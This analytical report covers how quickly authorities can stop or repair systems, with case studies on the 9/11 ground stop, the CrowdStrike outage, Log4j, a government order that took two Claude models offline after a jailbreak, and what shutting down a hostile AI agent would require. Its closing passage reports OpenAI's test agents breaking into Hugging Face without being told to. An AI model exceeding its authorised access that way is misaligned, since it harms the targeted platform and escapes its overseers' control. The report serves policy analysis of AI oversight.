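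Establishing legal authority caused no delay. Sliney was on his first day as national operations manager. FAA executives were still discussing a national ground stop when the Command Center ordered one. When asked why he had not gone through the usual chain of command, Sliney said he was responsible for the safe operation of the airspace and believed he had the authority. Belger later agreed with him. Early reports credited the order to the transport secretary, Norman Mineta, and Belger testified that people in Mineta's department were reaching the same conclusion at the same time.

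The military had formal power to take over the airspace, but using it at once or following the written plan to the letter would have made the emergency worse. General Ralph Eberhart commanded NORAD, the joint air defence command of the United States and Canada. He testified that his radars could not have kept four or five thousand planes from colliding. The plan, which dated from 1971, also required him to switch off navigation aids so that enemy bombers couldn't use them, but airliners needed those aids to land. At about 11:00 he declared a modified version that left the aids on and the FAA in charge of traffic.

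Small private planes were harder to stop. The country had more than 15,000 airports without a control tower, and officials admitted they could hardly prevent take-offs from them. On 12 September two fighters forced down a small Cessna in West Virginia. After limited flights resumed, some private operators used fake call signs to take off.

### Why the military could not stop the hijacked planes

NORAD's northeastern sector had nine minutes' notice of the first hijacking and no advance notice of the other three. Under the official procedure, a request for fighters went up through FAA headquarters and the Pentagon to the defence secretary's office, and then back down. The procedure was designed for a hijacked plane that was easy to find and hijackers who wanted to land.

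Boston's controllers skipped the procedure and phoned the military directly at 8:38. General Larry Arnold later recalled telling the sector's commander to "go ahead and scramble them, and we'll get authorities later." These shortcuts made little difference, because nobody could tell the pilots where to go. The first fighters took off at 8:53, about six minutes after Flight 11 crashed.

Bad information caused most of the delay after that. When a manager in New York tried to report the second hijacking, regional managers refused to be disturbed because they were discussing a hijacked plane, presumably the first. Controllers in Indianapolis assumed that the third plane had crashed and searched to the west and southwest, while it flew east undetected for 36 minutes. At 9:21 the FAA told the military that Flight 11, which had crashed 35 minutes earlier, was still flying and heading for Washington.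 Fighters took off from Virginia in response, but a confusing flight plan sent them out over the ocean. They were about 150 miles away when the third plane hit the Pentagon.

FAA headquarters knew about the hijacking of United 93 by 9:34. Fifteen minutes later, the Command Center suggested that somebody should decide whether to ask for fighters, and a headquarters official replied that everybody had just left the room. The military first heard of the hijacking at 10:07, four minutes after the plane crashed. The FAA, the White House and the Pentagon had each set up a separate conference call. Pentagon operators took 48 minutes to connect the FAA to the Pentagon's call, and the person who joined had no responsibility for hijackings.

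Vice President Dick Cheney authorised fighters to shoot down hijacked planes between 10:10 and 10:15. The order reached the northeastern sector at 10:31, but officers there did not pass it to their pilots because they were unsure what it meant. At 10:39 Cheney told the defence secretary, wrongly on both counts, that the pilots had the order and had already "taken a couple of aircraft out." Meanwhile, other fighters were taking off from a base near Washington with permission to shoot, without NORAD's knowledge.

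The officers had good reason to hesitate. A supposedly hijacked plane a few miles from Washington at 10:30 turned out to be a medical helicopter. Nobody could undo a mistaken shootdown, whereas the FAA could let a plane that had landed unnecessarily take off again. NORAD officials maintained that they would have stopped United 93 before it reached Washington. The Commission doubted this because NORAD would have had between 6 and 16 minutes to find the plane, get permission and act.

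Wrong information also persisted after the emergency. In 2003 NORAD officials told the Commission that they had learned of United 93's hijacking at 9:16, 12 minutes before it happened. The FAA's records also contradict one another. The National Security Archive's *FAA Believed Second 9/11 Plane Heading Towards NY for Emergency Landing* (2005) points out that one chronology has the agency reporting the second hijacking at 8:43, while another puts that report at about 9:03. The earlier time is hard to believe, because controllers did not suspect that hijacking until after 8:50.

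The FAA set up direct lines to NORAD after the attacks, but it was still unclear who could ask for what. Sliney testified in June 2004 that when an unidentified plane had recently approached New York, he had not known whether he could request fighters. It took several minutes to establish that he could, and by then the plane, which was on a photography flight, had passed Manhattan.

| Stage | Grounding civilian aircraft | Stopping the hijacked planes |
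|---|---|---|
| Detection | hijacking recognised at 8:25, 11 minutes after the first sign | military told of the first at 8:38, and too late of the others |
| Diagnosis | wider attack clear at 9:03 | fighters sent after a plane that had already crashed |
| Decision | ground stop at 9:25, order to land at 9:42 or 9:45 | shootdown authorised between 10:10 and 10:15 |
| Legal authority | used at once, endorsed afterwards | president's confirmation by 10:20 |
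| Execution | about two and a half hours | order never reached NORAD's pilots |
| Verification | radar showed the sky emptying, clear by 12:16 | leaders wrongly believed fighters had shot planes down |

### Two days to reopen, and much longer to recover

Mineta reopened the airspace to commercial flights at 11:00 on 13 September, 49 hours after the order to land. Each airport first had to pass an 11-point security check. The first list of approved airports had 52 names and grew to at least 200 within three hours (AIN, 2007). By 4:30 that afternoon, only 250 commercial aircraft were in the air. A week after the attacks, about 60% of commercial flights had resumed.

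Officials changed their minds several times during the reopening. Mineta cleared private planes to fly on 13 September but reversed the decision the same morning because the FBI and CIA objected. Crop dusters could fly again on 14 September, had to stop on the 16th after reports that terrorists might use them to spread chemicals, and resumed on the 18th. According to the FAA, many of its staff worked 14 to 16 hours a day for 45 days, partly on plans for the reopening. Reopening the airspace was harder than closing it because officials had to make a judgement about each airport and type of flight instead of giving everybody one instruction.

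On a normal weekday 1.6 million people flew, so the closure probably prevented around three million journeys. It also stranded about 30,000 people in Canada, according to an early estimate reported by PBS (2001). On 19 September the airlines asked Congress for $17.5 billion in cash and loan guarantees, according to Zwaniecki's *U.S. Airlines Ask Congress for $17,500 Million Aid Package* (2001). Transportation Weekly's *Congress Passes Airline Support Bill* (2001) reported that both houses had passed an aid bill by large majorities within two weeks of the attacks. Continental and US Airways announced about 23,000 layoffs between them. The shutdown caused only part of this damage, since many people were afraid to fly and the industry was already struggling.

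### What an AI system would need

For a similar order to work on an AI system, the system would need most of these features:

- A single operator, or a few, that can reach every running copy. The June 2026 order that took two Claude models offline concerned models of this kind. Somebody who has downloaded a model's weights is more like a private pilot at an airfield without a tower.
- A count of running copies that doesn't depend on the AI's own reports. On three of the four planes the hijackers switched off the transponder, and controllers had to search for them with plain radar. Records of chip use or network traffic might serve the same purpose for AI.
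- A safe way to stop. Controllers brought planes down at airports with room for them. A hospital that relies on a model would need a way to finish urgent tasks and a substitute to switch to.
- Staff who regularly stop parts of the system, so that a complete stop is a larger version of familiar work.
- Someone on duty who may give the order without asking headquarters, and who can expect support afterwards if the decision was reasonable.
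- Conditions for restarting that officials have agreed in advance.

The first feature matters most, because an order can't stop a copy it never reaches. Even if the order reached every copy, a government hunting for a hostile AI agent would be in a position more like NORAD's than the FAA's. Stopping all the systems that comply could still help, since anything left running would be easier to notice. But officials would also have to recognise permitted exceptions, the equivalents of the medical helicopter near Washington.

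## Repairing software everywhere at once: the CrowdStrike outage of 2024

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but customers needed more than ten days to get nearly all of their machines running again.

Governments could do little to speed up the repairs in July 2024. The United States has some power to force software repairs, but it would not have helped much. In December 2021 the government ordered its own agencies to fix a dangerous flaw within six days, and earlier that year the FBI deleted hackers' files from private servers without asking the owners. By November 2026, officials were blaming hurried repairs for a new series of outages.

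### Seventy-eight minutes

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, watches an organisation's computers for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where a mistake can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company releases new versions of the program in stages, starting with its own staff, and that customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. Falcon also uses small files to detect new attack methods, and CrowdStrike sent these out faster, without those stages.

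The file that CrowdStrike released at 04:09 UTC contained 21 fields, but Falcon was built to handle 20. The mismatch made Falcon read past the end of its data, which crashed Windows. An automatic checker should have rejected the file, but a bug in the checker let it through. CrowdStrike trusted the checker partly because four similar files had caused no trouble since March.

At 05:27 the company replaced the file, and machines that connected after that were safe. Until then, the update had disabled an average of about 109,000 computers a minute. It was the middle of the night in the United States, so office computers that were switched off were unaffected, but in Australia it was Friday afternoon, during working hours.

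Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the outage affected 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1% of the total. The damage was out of proportion to that share because CrowdStrike's customers run so many essential services. Airlines cancelled 3,000 flights and delayed another 11,800, according to PYMNTS's *Trending*. Hospitals called off operations, some emergency call centres stopped working and banks could not process trades. At a hearing in September 2024, a congressman cited an insurance company's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025).

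### Why the repairs took days

A crashed computer could not easily download the corrected file, because it crashed again when it restarted. GeekWire reported that somebody had to start it in Windows' safe mode and delete the bad file by hand.

Sources disagree about how many machines had to be repaired by hand. The Congressional Research Service's *The July 19th Global IT Outages* (2024), written four days after the failure, says most customers could reboot and receive the safe version. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) says every affected computer needed direct manual access. Some machines probably recovered after a restart, but CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) is closer to the second account. It describes the early repairs as manual and says the company introduced automated methods only on 22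 July.

| Time since the update (approximate) | Progress |
|---|---|
| 78 minutes | CrowdStrike withdraws the update |
| 6 hours | 58% of disrupted hospital services back |
| 48 hours | 92% of disrupted hospital services back |
| 3 days | automated repair begins |
| 6 days | over 97% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors online |
| 11 days | about 99% online |

The hospital figures come from Tully and colleagues, who scanned hospitals' internet addresses from outside and found disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals they could measure. The scans could not detect computers on the wards, which may have taken longer to repair than the servers. Some of the disruptions may also have been caused by a separate failure in Microsoft's cloud service that began the day before. The other percentages compare the number of Falcon sensors online with the number online the week before. That number normally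 varies by about 1% from week to week, so 99% is close to a full recovery. But the comparison includes machines that never crashed, so more than 3% of the crashed ones may still have been down on the sixth day.

Recovering to 99% took about 200 times as long as withdrawing the update. A government that had noticed the fault instantly and ordered CrowdStrike to stop could have saved at most 78 minutes, and the millions of machines that had already crashed would still have needed repair. Shutting down an AI agent would likewise not repair the computers it had already corrupted.

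### What governments did

The US cybersecurity agency CISA published its first alert at 11:30 a.m. Washington time, ten hours after CrowdStrike had withdrawn the update, according to the log in CISA's *Widespread IT Outage Due to CrowdStrike Update* (2024). Most of the alert repeated CrowdStrike's diagnosis and told customers where to find the company's instructions. CISA also held online briefings for more than 1,000 federal staff and examined whether attackers could exploit the outage. CISA's *JCDC’s Industry-Government Collaboration Speeds Mitigation of CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024) calls the response successful but does not estimate how much sooner any system recovered because of it.

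Companies and their customers did the repairs. Microsoft sent hundreds of engineers to help and released a tool that let technicians repair a machine from a USB drive. A government would have struggled to add much, since few agencies have spare technicians, and outsiders could not have walked into a bank and started its computers in safe mode. Officials also would not have known where to send technicians. Tully and colleagues knew of no public or private body that could see in near real time which hospital systems were working.

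CISA's warnings about fraud were probably its most useful contribution. Criminals registered websites that imitated CrowdStrike's and circulated a malicious file that seemed aimed at its Latin American customers. During an AI incident, a hostile agent could send false repair instructions in the same way, and technicians would need a way to tell which instructions were real.

Better software design would have saved more time than a faster government response. At the hearing, Representative Eric Swalwell recalled that another security firm, Symantec, had crashed its customers' computers with a bad update in 2007. Symantec then started releasing updates gradually, moved code out of the kernel and built a way to automatically restore a broken machine to its last working state. CrowdStrike began releasing these files gradually only after its own failure in 2024.

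### Ordering agencies to fix Log4j

CISA can do more than advise when the computers belong to the federal government. Log4j is free software that records what a program is doing, and developers had built it into thousands of products. On 24 November 2021 an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba privately told Log4j's volunteer maintainers about a flaw that let an attacker run code on someone else's server. The flaw became public on 9 December, and the maintainers released a fix the next day. One company saw scanning for vulnerable servers surge within two hours of the flaw becoming public, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022).

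CISA's *ED 22-02* (2021), an emergency directive issued on 17 December, gave civilian agencies until 5 p.m. on 23 December to find every affected system that accepted data from the internet and update it, apply a temporary protection or take it off the network. Agencies had until 28 December to report what they had done. CISA did not have to wait for legal authority, because a standing law lets the government issue such orders when it reasonably suspects a serious threat to an agency's information.

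Agencies worked hard over the Christmas holidays, but not all of them finished. In early January CISA said the large agencies had met the deadline, according to The CyberWire's *Log4j Risk mitigation (and the risks are both technical and regulatory)* (2022). CISA then corrected itself. Lamar Johnson of the trade publication MeriTalk quoted a spokesperson who said the agencies had fixed thousands of internet-connected systems and made "significant progress", but that some were still working on the rest. Federal News Network reported that outside researchers found 17 vulnerable systems at the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, that the department hadn't identified.

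At least one civilian agency failed to patch a server. CISA investigated a break-in there in mid-2022 and found that hackers had entered through the Log4j flaw on that server. CISA's *Iranian Government-Sponsored APT Actors Compromise Federal Network, Deploy Crypto Miner, Credential Harvester* (2022) does not name the agency.

Much of the work was finding the software, because there was no list of the products that contained Log4j. One cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on the response, or about 16 years of work for one person. The maintainers also had to release three more upgrades by 28 December as researchers found further flaws, so an agency that patched on the first day might have had to patch four times in under three weeks. The Cyber Safety Review Board expected vulnerable copies to survive for a decade or longer. It also found that attackers had exploited the flaw less than many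 experts predicted. The hurried patching may partly explain this, but the Board noted that nobody had reliable figures on attacks.

The directive did not apply to the military, the intelligence agencies or other national security systems. It covered contractors only where they handled an agency's information, and it did not cover other private companies, including most hospitals and banks. The Federal Trade Commission could only warn those companies that they might face legal action if they neglected the flaw.

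### Deleting files from private servers

The FBI has directly accessed private computers, though only for a narrow purpose. In January and February 2021, hackers used previously unknown flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an e-mail server program, to plant web shells, small files that let them return later. Microsoft disclosed the flaws and released a fix on 2 March. Owners removed thousands of web shells themselves, but hundreds remained on American servers at the end of the month.

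On 13 April the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed one group's remaining files, 42 days after the flaws became public. The FBI sent a command through each web shell, the hackers' own back door, that told the server to copy the file as evidence and then delete it. Verdict reported that a court in Houston had approved this without the owners' knowledge or permission. The FBI tried to notify the owners afterwards by e-mail.

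Much of the 42 days was a deliberate wait for owners to act. That was reasonable, since owners dealt with most of the infected servers and an agency shouldn't enter private computers when a warning is enough. But a harm that doubled every day would have grown enormously in that time.

The FBI didn't patch the servers or look for other malware. Its method worked only on running computers with a known way in, so it couldn't have repaired the machines that CrowdStrike had crashed, which could not receive commands. The operation also didn't cover servers abroad or American servers where other groups had left different files.

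| Stage | CrowdStrike outage | Log4j in federal agencies | Exchange web shells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | within 78 minutes | flaw reported 24 November 2021, public 9 December | hacking from January 2021, public 2 March |
| Diagnosis | within the same 78 minutes | fix written by 5 December | remaining infections clear by the end of March |
| Decision | company withdrew the update at 78 minutes | order on 17 December | by 13 April |
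| Legal authority | none needed | standing law | court approval |
| Execution | about 99% recovered in 11 days | 6-day deadline, some agencies late | hundreds of files removed by 13 April |
| Verification | sensors reported back to CrowdStrike | agency reports, plus outside researchers | no check for other malware |

### The patching load in 2026

Security staff now face far more flaws than in 2021, when Log4j was exceptional. The technology site Clubic reported that by mid-November 2026 researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. Many of these flaws had been in the software for years, so finding them can make it safer, but only once somebody installs the fixes. Microsoft alone fixed more than 1,200 in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according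 to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026).

That month a series of large systems failed within a week. Kuo (2026), in *Patch Me If You Can*, lists them by day:

- Thursday 12 November: Microsoft's Outlook e-mail failed for users in more than 70 countries.
- Friday 13 November: the FAA stopped departures nationwide, its longest ground stop since September 2001.
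- Monday 16 November: customers of five large banks had trouble reaching their accounts, and United Airlines delayed departures for about 90 minutes.
- Tuesday 17 November: several Apple services and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) went down.

Banks and the NSA reportedly blamed US outages on rushed fixes for flaws that AI had found (Stanciuc, 2026, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*). Secretary of State Marco Rubio also said that patching was causing short-term disruption.

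This explanation is plausible but hard to check. The companies and agencies blamed ordinary problems with a router, a network upgrade and a software release, any of which could go wrong without a security fix. Officials also had a reason to prefer an account that didn't involve an attack. Rushed patching probably caused some of the failures, but not necessarily all of them.

### Patching fast or staying exposed

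Theresa Payton, a former White House chief information officer, says organisations face "two difficult, no-good choices": they can patch at machine speed and risk breaking essential systems, or delay and leave those systems open to attackers who use AI (Matthews, *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*). Publishing a fix can make waiting more dangerous, because attackers can study it to find the flaw. The Cyber Safety Review Board suspected that news of the Log4j flaw got out early this way, but could not prove it.

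Suppose an organisation could test a patch for *t* days before installing it. Testing lowers the chance of an outage by *r*, an outage would cost *B*, the chance of an attack through the flaw is *a* per day, and an attack would cost *A*. Testing first is the better choice when

*r* × *B* > *t* × *a* × *A*.

Suppose five days of testing a security update would cut a hospital's risk of a $1 million outage from 2% to 0.5%, a benefit worth $15,000. If an attack would cost $20 million, the hospital should test first only if the daily chance of an attack during the delay is below about 1 in 6,700. These figures are invented, but the decision depends heavily on whether anyone is using the flaw that the update fixes.

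Attackers use very few of the software flaws recorded each year. VulnCheck puts the share at about 1.4%, which would be around 1,400 of the flaws recorded in 2026, or four or five a day. An organisation can therefore test most patches properly and rush only the patches for those few. CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. When it added Log4j, the normal deadline for federal agencies was two weeks, but the emergency order cut it to six days. But a flaw gets onto any such list only after somebody has been attacked.

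Releasing updates in stages makes the choice easier. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1% of machines and waited 78 minutes, it might have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million, and everyone else would have received the new protection an hour or two late. That delay is well worth accepting unless an attack is spreading within the hour. Staging would help less with a patch that fails only on machines running one bank's old software, because the machines in the first stage might all be fine.

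A government that sets a short deadline for everyone risks causing many outages at once. The Log4j order reduced that risk by letting agencies apply a temporary protection or disconnect a system when they couldn't safely update it. Disconnecting a system might disrupt a hospital as much as a crash would, but the hospital could choose the time and warn its staff.

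## The June 2026 order that took two Claude models offline

On the evening of 12 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic switched off its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all customers worldwide. That afternoon, the US Commerce Department had ordered the company to stop foreigners from using them. This was the first time the government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

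The order is good evidence of how quickly a government can shut down a hosted model, which customers use over the internet while the developer keeps control of it. But this was an easy case, because Anthropic obeyed and the models had been on the market for only three days. In the same year, the Pentagon needed about seven months to stop using Claude because many of its systems already relied on it.

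### Three days from release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards to stop people from using it for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, which lets trusted partners use Anthropic's strongest models to find flaws in their own software. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and officials had not objected.

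Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Friday went as follows, in Washington time:

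- Early in the day, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable, according to one of them.
- At 1 p.m. the government phoned to give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company.
- At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary.
- By about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

The 90-minute deadline is less certain than the other times. Axios and Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) both attribute it to anonymous sources close to Anthropic, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) doesn't mention it. If the sources are right, the deadline passed at 2:30 p.m. with the models still running, and the letter came almost three hours later with an order that took effect immediately. Persuasion had failed that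 morning, and Anthropic complied only after it was legally ordered to.

The shutdown was complete roughly a day after Jassy's warning, nine hours after the phone call, and less than five hours after the letter.

As with American airspace in 2001, restoring access took much longer than cutting it off. Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

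According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier in the meantime, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stops Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

### How the letter worked

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a tool of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports. It works in four steps:

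1. The bureau decides that certain exports carry an unacceptable risk, for instance that a foreign military's intelligence service will end up with them.
2. It privately informs one company that those exports now need a licence. The requirement applies at once, without the public notice and comment that normally come before a new rule.
3. The company has to apply for a licence and may not export until it gets one.
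4. If it exports anyway, it faces civil or criminal penalties. Lutnick threatened both, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

The bureau had regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Those letters usually concerned particular customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national.

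The order also skipped the review that the State, Defense and Energy departments give ordinary applications for export licences. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that an "is informed" letter doesn't need their formal approval (S&P Global (2026)). Skipping the review saved time but left fewer people to catch a mistake. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters instead of public rules that apply to everyone.

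Americans lost the models too because of how US law defines an export. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the law counts it as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Lutnick's order therefore applied to foreign students in Boston and to Anthropic's own foreign employees, though not to permanent residents. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so the only way to be sure of complying was to switch the two models off for everyone. Its older models stayed online. Officials had probably expected the shutdown, since they had already asked the company to withdraw the models completely.

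### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak that made a "cyber weapon" usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quotes him as saying the company "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety." An official told Axios that no other company's model posed the same threat, because none had reached Mythos's level.

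Officials had been uneasy for weeks. They had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. This history supports Kessler's statement to Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call". The decision was also less sudden than it looked, because some officials had wanted controls before they heard of the jailbreak.

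Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. On 12 June it said Amazon's researchers had used the jailbreak to find a few minor flaws that were already known. By 30 June it had acknowledged that Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, but it said every other model it tested could do the same, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any normal defender would ask.

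Anthropic had a strong financial interest in playing down the problem, and it had chosen to show Moussouris the report. But it named the models it had tested, so others could repeat the comparison. Lutnick's letter gave no reasons. On the public evidence, the jailbreak alone did not justify a worldwide shutdown. Officials may have had secret information or worried that a worse jailbreak would follow. Anthropic itself expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

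Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on four questions: how much it lets a user do that existing tools don't, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill someone needs to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Such a scale would have helped in June, because they disagreed mainly about the first question.

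Several critics suspected the order was politically motivated. The administration had been fighting Anthropic since the winter over the military's use of Claude, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the June order. CEPA, a US think tank, complained that the government had reviewed the model before launch and then disabled it with a tool meant for foreign adversaries, while the company was suing the administration. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether officials can now switch off an American model whenever somebody reports a flaw. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, was more cautious and thought the order might reflect either a legitimate security concern or a disproportionate response.

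*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, to release its GPT-5.6 model only to vetted partners at first. That makes it less likely that officials acted purely out of hostility to Anthropic. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order three days after its own. The earlier fight probably made officials less willing to give Anthropic the benefit of the doubt, even if they sincerely believed the jailbreak was dangerous.

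### Is answering a prompt an export?

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for using the regulation to cover foreigners of every nationality.

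More basically, Anthropic may not have been exporting anything. A customer sends Fable a question and gets an answer, but the weights stay on servers the customer can't see into. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and that the bureau said in 2016 that potential access is not a release. The Commerce Department could reply that access gives away part of the technology, because rivals can train their own models on Fable's answers, a method called distillation. The essay finds this unconvincing because the rules don't treat giving a foreigner the version of a program that computers run as a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

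The bureau itself advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export, which also weakens the government's case. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, offers a better argument for the government. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use certain controlled items, so an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might itself be an export. This would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. Rozenshtein called the government's authority plausible, but Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal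 ground."

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the judge little to decide. The legal doubts did not slow the shutdown, because Anthropic complied before objecting. Another company might keep its model running if its lawyers expected to win.

### Seven months to remove Claude from the Pentagon

Until early 2026, Claude was the only AI model the Pentagon allowed in classified settings, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" by 27 February, and it refused on 26 February.

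President Trump then told every federal agency to "immediately cease" using Anthropic's technology, but the Pentagon and other agencies that already used Claude had six months to phase it out, according to ExecutiveGov. On 27 February Hegseth also declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage. No US business had received that label before. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)), which made the deadline 2 September.

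The Pentagon missed the deadline. On 10 September its technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. A Korean article on the BBC's report, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude. Michael admitted that depending on a single model had been a mistake.

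During the handover, the Pentagon banned its contractors from using Claude in military work but required Anthropic to keep supplying it. The Pentagon reportedly used Claude in the war with Iran after the ban (Ticong, 2026, *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*). It's hard to believe that officials who feared imminent sabotage would have kept the software for months, although removing it overnight would have disrupted military operations during a war.

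Because Hegseth had used two different laws, Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, and they disagreed:

- In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the ban on federal use in late March and struck down one designation on 27 August. In the *Anthropic v. DOW summary judgment order* (2026) she found that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government. The Pentagon may still choose another supplier, as Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, explains.
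- In Washington, the federal appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and it was still pending in November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it.

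Claude is therefore barred from Pentagon contracts, but civilian agencies could still buy it in the autumn for $1 per user (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). Anthropic waited more than two weeks for its first ruling in California, almost as long as the June export controls lasted. A judge can act faster in an emergency, but the government may lift a short shutdown before any court decides whether it was lawful.

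| Stage | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Claude in the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Jassy told officials on 11 June, two days after release | dispute over contract terms from January |
| Diagnosis | severity still disputed when the controls ended | security risk disputed in two courts |
| Decision | by 1 p.m. on 12 June, according to a company source | 27 February |
| Legal authority | existing regulations, letter at 5:21 p.m. | formal finding on 3 March, removal order on 6 March |
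| Execution | off by about 10 p.m., 9 hours after the decision | about 7 months |
| Verification | loss of access visible to users, new safeguards tested by the government | official's estimate that 90% of classified work had moved by 10 September |

### Refusal, copies and dependent services

Anthropic had strong reasons to obey in June. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a criminal case could have ruined the sale. A company with less to lose might have refused, and the penalties in Lutnick's letter would have come later without stopping the model. Officials would then have needed another way to stop the model, perhaps through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose cloud services also offered Fable, or under one of the proposed shutdown laws.

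The letter also worked because Anthropic could cut off every customer. It could not have stopped anyone from using a stolen copy of the weights or another company's model. Anthropic reported that Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same flaws and write the same exploit code as Fable. If that is right, taking Fable offline did little to keep those abilities from attackers.

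Few essential services can have depended on models that were three days old, and customers could go back to Anthropic's earlier ones. The organisations using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software probably lost the most. The Pentagon's experience is a better guide to losing a model that hospitals or banks had used for a year. A government could probably still have such a model switched off in an evening, but its users might need months to replace it.

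## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

Over the weekend of 11 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face without being told to. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July but did not know whose agents they were. OpenAI took another week to discover that the agents were its own.

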